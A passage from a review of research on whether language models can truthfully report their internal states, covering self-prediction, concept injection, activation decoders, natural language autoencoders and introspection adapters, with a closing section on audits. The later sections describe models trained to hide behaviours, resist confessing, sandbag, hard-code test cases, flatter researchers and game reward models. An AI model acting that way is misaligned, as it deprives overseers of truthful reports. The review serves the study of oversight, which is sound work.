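In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) returned to training both models on the same data, but with a much wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent look through a model's responses to mostly real user prompts, pick out something unexpected and edit the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

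Each such experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about each model, then tested them on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no training on claims about either model, did at least about as well as the trained models.

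Li and colleagues found a clear self-advantage with the same two base models when the task was to predict an answer without a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest the effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no advantage in predicting the influence of hints. Another possibility is that a varied task takes more data, because both models first have to learn how the subject generally behaves, and a privileged signal might become useful only after that.

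| Study | What the models predict or explain | Did the outsider train on the subject? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes | Subject leads by 13 to 17 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether "Are you sure?" changes an answer | Yes | Subject trails by 2 points |
| Li and colleagues | A multiple-choice answer without the hint | Yes | Subject leads by 7 to 25 points |
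| Song and colleagues, on grammar | The subject's own sentence probabilities | No, and neither did the subject | No lead over near relatives |
| Song and colleagues, on temperature | The subject's sampling temperature | No, and neither did the subject | No lead, and accuracy at chance |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons that help predict related answers | No | Subject leads by 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a free-form response | Yes | No lead |

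Self-simulation could also explain part of this pattern. The large leads come from tasks where the subject can work out one short answer internally. Predicting a sycophantic change of mind involves comparing two answers, and many of the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues study appear only over a long response. An experiment could test this explanation by limiting their claims to behaviours visible in the first word.

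*Me, Myself, and π*, a 2026 benchmark paper, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, but that success doesn't readily carry over between tasks or models. This fits the view that the effect depends on the task. Barez and colleagues similarly judge that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

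### Injecting a concept

Self-prediction experiments check a model's claims against its behaviour, while concept injection can check them against its activations because the experimenter puts a known concept there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method on a range of Claude models. To obtain a vector for capital letters, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer as the model processed the conversation. Control trials had no injection, so the correct answer was no.

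With the capitals vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said it noticed something before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified concepts about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength, and the other models did so less often. The control trials matter as much as this hit rate, because a model that claimed to notice something just as often without an injection would not be detecting injections. Having to name the right concept also makes a lucky guess less likely.

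Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and that only their detection and naming of the concept can be verified. Opus 4.1 may have been confabulating when it added that the thought was "overly intense".

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. This would be a serious limitation for a reporter, which could warn developers that something unusual was happening in the vault's control system but couldn't tell them whether the diamond was still there.

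In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models in Lindsey's experiments detected the injections. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, whose activations are not accessible outside Anthropic, so the result limits what one can infer from Lindsey's experiments but doesn't directly contradict them.

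Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In one of these, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the labels describe the conflict between a fact the model learned in training (the capital of France is Paris) and a false statement in the prompt (it is Rome). Each of two measures has three possible labels, and Gemma-3-27B predicted them correctly 48% and 42% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. Predicting the labels this accurately therefore didn't require access to the model's internal state.

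Much of this debate is about a more demanding ability than a reporter needs. For a model to count as introspecting, Singh and colleagues require it to represent facts *about* its own representations, and Lindsey doesn't count a direct translation of an internal state into words as introspective awareness. A direct translator only has to do that translation. To say whether the diamond is safe, a model needs to report what it has concluded about the diamond, but it needn't represent the fact that it has reached a conclusion. A model could therefore fail the strict tests of introspection and still be a good reporter.

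### Access is not honesty

Reliable privileged access would be a good reason to build a reporter from the subject's own weights. If the advantage comes from self-simulation, a separate copy of the subject that reads the same text could share it. An external decoder would have to learn the subject's behaviour from examples. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way stopped improving well short of the subject's accuracy.

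But a model may have access to a fact and still not report it. Some of the older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's experiments, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. The two versions came from the same pretrained model, so at least part of the difference was in what they were willing to say. A model with something to hide could be more selective about what it withholds. Lindsey also warns that introspective awareness might make deception more sophisticated, and Binder and colleagues suggest that it could help copies of a model coordinate without communicating. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they say it is an open question how this setting relates to one where models try to obscure their reasoning.

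A report can also be faithful to the activations and still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's response and asked the model about it. The model responded that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the activations before that response, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its internal state, as a reporter's should, but was false because the model had never chosen the word.

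The subject may also be able to alter its internal state. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and found that their activations represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it. The word appeared in the prompt in both cases, so this difference is better evidence of control than the word's presence in the activations alone. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. The control was only partial, because the models still represented the word above baseline when told not to. This is encouraging for an overseer because it suggests that a model can't simply clear a topic from its activations on request.

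Some accurate self-reports don't depend on the model's current state. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can describe their code as insecure, but Song and colleagues suggest in their grammar study that pretraining may already have linked that kind of code with that description. An auditor could still use such a report to discover a model's habit, but not to find out what happened to the diamond in one episode, because the model couldn't have learned that in training.

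Training a model to report on itself also changes the model, so its reports may describe the model as it was before training. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalizing changes in Qwen3-8B's behaviour on ordinary conversations. The penalty kept its behaviour almost the same but didn't improve its predictions about itself.

Even a willing model may be able to report only some of what it represents. In Lindsey's injection trials, the concept was in the activations every time, but the best models named it in only about a fifth of cases. In the grammar experiment, models chose the right sentence well above chance by either measure, but their direct and prompted choices agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They seem to use some knowledge of language when producing text that they don't use when answering questions about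 language. A model's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that it lacks that knowledge.

Training can help models report more of this knowledge. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 32.6% to 49.4%. Developers may need an external decoder or a probe to find what the subject model still can't report. A probe can detect a fact without describing it in words, but only if someone knows what to look for and has labelled examples.

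## Control experiments: whether reports come from the activations

A decoder can give the right answer without reading it from the subject's activation. It may rely on text inversion, or recognize the topic and answer from its own general knowledge. Suppose the subject reads a sentence about the United States, and someone asks the decoder for the country's currency. The activation may represent the dollar, but the decoder only needs to recognize the country to answer correctly.

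In both cases, the decoder would have given the same answer even if the subject had concluded something different. Experimenters therefore need controls that show where an answer came from.

### Benchmarks that need no activation

The simplest control is to give a model the text instead of the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did this with six sets of questions from earlier decoder research. The questions were about the currency of a country, the country a food comes from, an athlete's sport and position, the maker of a product and the constellation of a star. The researchers compared Patchscopes and a copied decoder trained on LatentQA with the same base model reading the text and the question. Averaged over the six sets, the accuracies were:

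| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Same model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though its scoring was lenient. The researchers inserted each activation at every decoder layer in turn and counted the result as correct if any output contained the answer.

Equal scores don't prove that the LatentQA decoder relied on text inversion, so the researchers also tested whether text inversion could achieve similar scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model that received no activations. The Llama model averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the decoder's performance, though the best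 version averaged only about 30% when reconstructing from a single activation.

A human simulator would also do well on these benchmarks, because a person who read the text could answer most of the questions or look up the answers.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to write questions that are harder to answer by text inversion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. In a separate test, an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text, but only 1.26 with just the final activation.

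This is some evidence that activations can provide information beyond the text, although the score was still low. A copied decoder could also pass such tests by recovering the first part of the reasoning and continuing it much as the subject would.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

To separate the decoder's knowledge from the subject's, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the subject on their biographies and on interviews with them. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The decoder started from the same base model but didn't receive this training.

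In the first version of the dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit common associations with the person's name, so a decoder could guess some of them. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the researchers mixed up the attributes between people. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the attributes were invented too. The researchers then made a larger Fantasy dataset with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and used it to train the decoder as well. Finally, they paired this better-informed decoder with a subject that had never learned about the people. Averaging each method's accuracy over the six attributes gives:

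| What the subject knows | What the decoder knows | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | Only the common associations | 33% | 23% |
| Shuffled attributes | Only the common associations | 4% | 12% |
| Invented attributes | Nothing relevant | 0% | 0% |
| Invented attributes, larger dataset | The same attributes | 24% | 35% |
| Nothing relevant | The invented attributes | 27% | 37% |

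In the last two rows, the decoders were apparently recognizing a name and reporting what they themselves had learned about it. They did about as well when the subject had learned nothing about the people as when it had learned all the facts. On the shuffled dataset, the decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the subject had learned.

The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret. A subject that reads a person's name doesn't necessarily retrieve that person's favourite drink, so the activation may not have contained the answer. Even a simple classifier trained directly on the activations averaged only about 25% on the larger dataset.

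This kind of control needs a decoder whose knowledge differs from the subject's. A self-decoder can't meet this requirement, and a copied decoder can meet it only if one of the two models learns something the other doesn't after the copy is made. A correct answer about anything learned before then could come from either model.

This may not matter much for questions about what the subject generally knows, because the copy's memory is a good guide to the subject's. It matters for questions about what the subject concluded on a particular occasion. The copy has no memory of whether someone tampered with the camera in one episode, but it may recover the evidence and reach its own conclusion, which could differ from the subject's.

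An external decoder is easier to test because it already responds differently from the subject to many inputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues propose collecting such inputs, then checking whether the subject's activations change the decoder's response. But their own external decoder barely worked. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six original question sets, while the copy of Llama scored between 41% and 84%.

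### How a natural language autoencoder works

The decoders above learn from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder learns from the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two networks, both copied from the subject, as follows:

1. They run the subject on some text and save an activation, h, from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale h to length 1.
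2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description, z, made up of a few short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z but never receives h. A final linear transformation turns its last activation into an estimate, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

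FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Unmodified copies of the subject write nonsense at first, so training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads truncated texts and describes the features a language model might use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn them back into activations. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

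The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's initial behaviour helps keep the text readable. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching 0.6–0.8 in the finished systems.

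Text inversion could satisfy this objective too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. A description can't repeat the whole input, because the training texts were longer than the limit for descriptions, but it may not need to. In a small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor given the exact last 64 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for ordinary descriptions of the same model's activations. A verbalizer that could recover those tokens exactly would therefore have earned a higher reward than one that wrote ordinary descriptions.

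A human simulator could also achieve a fairly good reconstruction, since a person who read the text could describe its topic, style and last words.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

The training objective compares two vectors without testing whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and describing what it does. Their example is a description saying that a state fires on words like "sorry" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might barely change the reconstruction score.

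An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested how far truth and reconstruction can come apart. The researchers trained one autoencoder with the usual warm start. For another, they asked Claude for deliberately implausible descriptions, then used the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in the results on 1,000 new texts:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
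|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately implausible descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when it made up everything else. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims might also have carried information if they varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn.

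Reinforcement learning removes some false content. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description in the warm start, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. That reason for removal doesn't apply to a false statement that varies between activations in a way that helps reconstruction.

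The experiment used one small model, and the ordinary autoencoder was very inaccurate. About 64% of the claims that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were accurate, as were 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen autoencoder. A higher FVE in one model than in another is therefore weak evidence that the first model's autoencoder is more truthful.

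*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well a reconstructor can detect a single false claim, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the original description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The original description produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons.

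The harder test changed one claim in the original description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original gave the better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with chance. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction from the unchanged description was already about 22 degrees from the true activation.

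This test assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful because most claims from autoencoders for this model are false or implausible. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones. The tiny change in error is better evidence of the problem, because it shows how little any one claim affects the reward.

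Denamganaï also tested only claims that someone could check against the conversation. Claims about what the model plans or intends matter more for oversight, but labelling them true or false would require solving ELK.

There is a further problem that would remain with a perfect reconstructor. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that when activations have length 1, the lowest expected error for a description z is

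2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that rules out up and down halves the number of possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as all four did, so the expected error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by including this information.

A stronger check is to intervene on the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation in the middle of a rhyming couplet and replaced its references to a rabbit with references to a mouse. They reconstructed activations from both descriptions and added the difference to the subject's activation. About half the time, the subject ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This shows that the description picked out something that affects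 the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that it doesn't show what kind of state was picked out. In a similar experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" affected whether the model chose even numbers, but the altered state could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers.

### Whether descriptions become more truthful with training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which gave some reason to expect that training would reduce confabulation. However, the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Šekrst and Geld note that deleting a false but relevant claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. They think the reconstructor was responding to how close each claim was to the subject matter,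 and that deleting true claims did the most harm because they were usually the closest.

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation increased during training. They measured the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support, and combined it with the number of writing defects into an index. The index correlated with the FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Since both rose over the same training period, the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

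Descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released also contained many unsupported claims. The table's third column shows how often another model could answer questions about the source text using only the description.

| Subject | Contradicted or unsupported claims | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
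| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

Descriptions can thus be informative even if most of their claims are wrong. A description with an invented quotation from the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history. Lek and colleagues also found that, during training, descriptions became better at distinguishing closely related texts, so the gain wasn't limited to general topics.

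They then changed the reward by introducing Flow-NLA, which reconstructs an activation from a noisy version of it and the description. This lets the reward capture information that ordinary reconstruction misses. In the four-direction example, noise might leave it unclear whether the activation pointed right or up, and the description would show which. The new reward kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in confabulation, although it still didn't depend on whether the claims were true.

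Another approach is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded claims supported by the text and penalized false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss on most other tests. When they used the same supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

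All of these measures check reports against the visible text, which is a problem for ELK. In the vault example, the video would not show that a perfect fake had replaced the diamond. A judge that checked only the video would count a true report of the swap as confabulation and accept a human simulator's claim that the diamond is safe. Supervision based on such checks might reduce false claims about ordinary text but also make a verbalizer less likely to report hidden facts.

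Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times per item and kept only answers on which at least 80% of the samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items. Filtering by agreement helps remove random guesses, but a human simulator would give the same wrong answer about the diamond every time.

### Reasoning inside a single forward pass

A better test needs something the subject has worked out but not written down. One group of researchers gave models about 900 competition maths problems and made them answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen within a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers. They read the autoencoder's description of the last activation before the answer. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which each model answered 45 correctly and 78 incorrectly.

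| Content of the description | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's output, when it was correct | 84% | 78% |
| Clearly favours that output | 42% | 44% |
| Mentions the model's output, when it was wrong | 47% | 38% |
| Clearly favours that output | 0% | 10% |
| Mentions the correct answer, when the output was wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Gives fairly coherent reasoning for a correct output | 16% | 16% |
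| Gives fairly coherent reasoning for a wrong output | 1% | 0% |

The subject's wrong answers are the most useful for distinguishing between reporters. A direct translator should report the subject's mistaken conclusion, while a reporter that recovers the problem and solves it competently should give the correct answer. When the models were wrong, the descriptions mentioned the actual output more often than the correct answer, so they seem to contain some information about what the subject was going to answer. But they rarely made clear which of several numbers would be the output, and the subject may not yet have computed its answer at that layer.

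Even this difference doesn't rule out text inversion when the decoder is a copy of the subject, because the copy may recover the problem, solve it, and make the same mistake. The test would be better with an external decoder, which would be less likely to share the subject's particular mistakes.

Further controls gave more reason for caution. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions produced reconstructions as good as the real verbalizer's, although a single one usually did worse. The researchers also varied one number in a problem about the price of soup. For all three autoencoders, the average activation across the variants was closer to the true activations than the reconstructions were. An autoencoder with errors this large can't reliably track the small differences between calculations.

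An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B failed in a way that resembles human simulation. Given activations from the problem text, it could write convincing reasoning that led to the correct answer, and it seemed to do this just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had probably recovered the question, solved it, and presented its own solution as Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

### Writers' attributes and injected concepts

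Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't state well when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts from writers in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine native languages. They asked the model to identify the age group, period or native language from the text, then asked it again with only autoencoder descriptions of four to eight activations. Across 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

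This is stronger evidence than the benchmarks about currencies and athletes. The correct answers come from records about the writers, and a decoder wouldn't get them just by recovering the text and answering as Qwen3-8B does. The autoencoder apparently found information that the model represents while reading but doesn't use when answering a direct question.

The result is weaker evidence against human simulation. Bazzani and Mossing didn't compare the descriptions with human guesses, and a perceptive reader might be good at recognizing eighteenth-century prose. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions, so a capable enough reader could see the evidence. If the verbalizer's warm start followed the usual recipe, the verbalizer may also have learned to mention such clues from Claude's descriptions of style. Accuracy on historical period improved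 early in reinforcement learning and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving.

They also tested whether descriptions show why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. The researchers removed the wrong mark and ran the last question again to find out whether the mark had caused an error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar test, but only for whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which a reader can check in the text. The newer test depends on the model's behaviour, so a human simulator would have to guess. Performance improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions.

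Evaluation awareness has no such independent record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if any description indicated that the model thought it was in a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no response mentioned the possibility of a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

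A human simulator could produce the same pattern, because people also find artificial prompts suspicious. In the more informative experiment, the researchers altered the subject's activations with a vector for evaluation awareness. Descriptions mentioned testing more often when they added the vector and less often when they subtracted it, even on evaluations where the subject said nothing about being tested. This suggests that the verbalizer was responding to the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that the state it detected might represent the artificiality of the prompt rather than a belief about being tested.

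The tests differ in which kinds of reporter they could expose. The last column below covers a copy that recovers the text and works out an answer as the subject would. A direct translator should pass every test if the activation contains the answer.

| Test | Could a human simulator pass? | Could a copy pass by text inversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the input text | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction of the activation | To a large extent | Yes |
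| Facts taught only to the subject | No, unless they are guessable | Not if the copy predates the training |
| The subject's wrong answers to maths problems | Only when a person would make the same mistake | Yes, if it repeats the mistake |
| Writers' attributes | As far as a person could tell from the text | Only if it does better than the subject does when asked |
| Whether a hint changed an answer | Only by guessing | Possibly, by answering with and without the hint |
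| A concept that an experimenter injects | No, if the text gives no clue | No, if the text gives no clue |

Injecting concepts, as in Lindsey's experiments, is the cleanest control because the activations change while the text can stay the same. Bazzani and Mossing ran such a test with 58 concepts and found that the autoencoder got better at naming them for most of training. But an injected vector is a strong, isolated signal, whereas a model's own conclusion may be spread over many activations and mixed with everything else it represents. Unlike the vault, these tests also mostly lack visible evidence that would lead a person to a confident but wrong answer while the subject reaches the right one.

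## Audits of models trained to conceal something

The subjects in most of the control experiments had nothing to hide. To test reporters on subjects that do, researchers use model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular hidden behaviour or secret. Researchers can then score a report by comparing it with what they trained in. If a model developed a secret on its own, they would have to discover it some other way before they could score a report about it.

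Model organisms also help rule out human simulation, because a person couldn't name the secret from a prompt with no clue to it.

However, these audits are much easier than the problem ELK describes. A secret such as the word "moon" has an exact human translation, whereas the hardest attacks on the vault rely on physics that no human understands. Researchers usually implant the secret through a small amount of narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. The training also rewards the subject only for hiding its secret from users who ask about it, not for hiding it from a decoder.

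Testers know what the model was trained to conceal, which can influence how they set up the test. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed their decoder at the layer where earlier research had found a feature for the hidden objective. Output from decoders at a later layer never mentioned the objective. Developers looking for an unknown objective would not know which layer to choose.

### Training one adapter on many models

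An introspection adapter is a LoRA that makes fine-tuned models describe their own behaviour. To train one, Shenoy and colleagues start with an ordinary model, M (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in their main experiments), and fine-tune many copies of it. Each copy has its own weight change, Δᵢ, and its own known behaviour. For example, one copy downplays fire safety risks, and another introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling. The full collection has 682 models in eight categories.

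For each model, the researchers write general questions, x, about unusual behaviour, and first-person answers, y, that describe what the model does. They then train one adapter, A, across all the models to minimize

loss(A) = − average of log P(y | x), with P computed by M + Δᵢ + A

This training changes only A. Because the same A has to work with every Δᵢ, it has to make each model's answer depend on that model's own weights rather than memorize one confession.

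A second stage discourages false reports. The adapter writes several reports about models held out from the first stage, and a language model scores their accuracy from 1 to 10. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the adapter on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely. Some pairs contain a good report and a worse one, and others contain the true description and a description of an unrelated behaviour.

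The adapter can be small. On Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 LoRA at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out an ability the model already has. A model's own weights seem to make it easy to link knowledge of its habits to words. They don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

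### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or covertly promoting one country's interests. The models were trained to have these behaviours using example transcripts or synthetic documents, and then trained not to confess when questioned. An auditing agent, itself a language model, chats with each model and can use additional tools. It submits ten guesses and succeeds if any describes the hidden behaviour.

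Agents with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, averaged over 16 runs per model. Agents with the next-best tool succeeded 53% of the time, and those with the best white-box tool, which reads the subject's internals, succeeded 44% of the time. Activation oracles were among the white-box tools, so their success rate was at most 44%. The next-best tool must have been a black-box method, which works only with the subject's text. One such method in the comparison was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the subject's answer.

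The adapter and the activation oracles both use the subject's weights or a close relative's, so these figures don't compare the subject's own weights with an unrelated model's. The two methods differ far more in their training. The adapter learned from hundreds of models with labelled behaviours, a task very similar to AuditBench's, while the usual oracle learns from one ordinary model's activations. An oracle also receives only the activations that the agent selects, so an agent could fail by selecting the wrong ones. Training an oracle on activations from the same labelled models would make the comparison fairer.

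The result is still evidence that an inherited tendency to conceal doesn't always prevent disclosure. The AuditBench models generate their reports with the same weights that were trained not to confess, yet with the adapter on, 50 of the 56 produced a correct description at least some of the time.

### What the adapter leaves out

Shenoy and colleagues also tested models that had nothing in common with the adapter's training data. Nine of them answered encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful responses and otherwise behaved normally. A language model reviewed the adapter's reports about each one and chose the five most likely behaviours. At least one of the five was right 57.8% of the time, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports described the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption.

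Two further models came from an auditing game in which ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of responses from these models contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. A single such claim is only about twice as likely from a sandbagger, so it justifies further investigation but isn't enough to conclude that a model sandbags. The adapter didn't identify the specific sandbagging behaviour of either model.

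The most revealing failure involved a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its dozens of odd habits all served one hidden goal, which was to get high scores from reward models. Across 100 questions, the adapter reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with two for the unmodified model, but it never stated the goal. The adapter had been trained to report only one behaviour per model, so it may not have learned to identify a common cause.

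An overseer would most want to know the model's goal, because it predicts what the model will do in new situations. Developers could not tell from a list of habits how the model would behave if the vault's reward depended on the camera footage.

### When the concealment is already there

The standard procedure trains the adapter on ordinary models before applying it to the concealing one. Because the hidden behaviour is absent from the ordinary models, the adapter might report only what has changed. Developers who suspect their main model of concealing something may not have an earlier version they trust, and would then have to train the adapter on copies of the suspected model.

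To simulate this, Shenoy and colleagues started with an AuditBench model that already had a hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned it to have further behaviours and trained an adapter to report only those, so the original behaviour was present throughout training but never part of a correct answer. They did this with two models, one that gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and one that faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases.

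| When the hidden behaviour entered the model | Rate of correct descriptions, two behaviours |
|---|---|
| After adapter training | 22% and 26% |
| Before adapter training | 8% and 10% |
| No adapter | 0% |

The drop is large, but the adapter still produced some correct reports. Neither adapter in this comparison went through the DPO stage, which might have raised all the rates. An auditor can also ask more than once. If the answers were independent and each had an 8% chance of being correct, 20 answers would include at least one correct description about 81% of the time.

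The auditor would still have to recognize the correct description among the false ones. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often wrongly reports behaviours from its training data, especially when applied to the original model. Its reports also depend on the mix of models in that data. Including models with benign roles lowered the average rate of correct descriptions for one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to predict a harmful behaviour. A reporter with this bias could miss the rare harmful model that developers need to find.

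### An audit with a decoder copied from the concealing model

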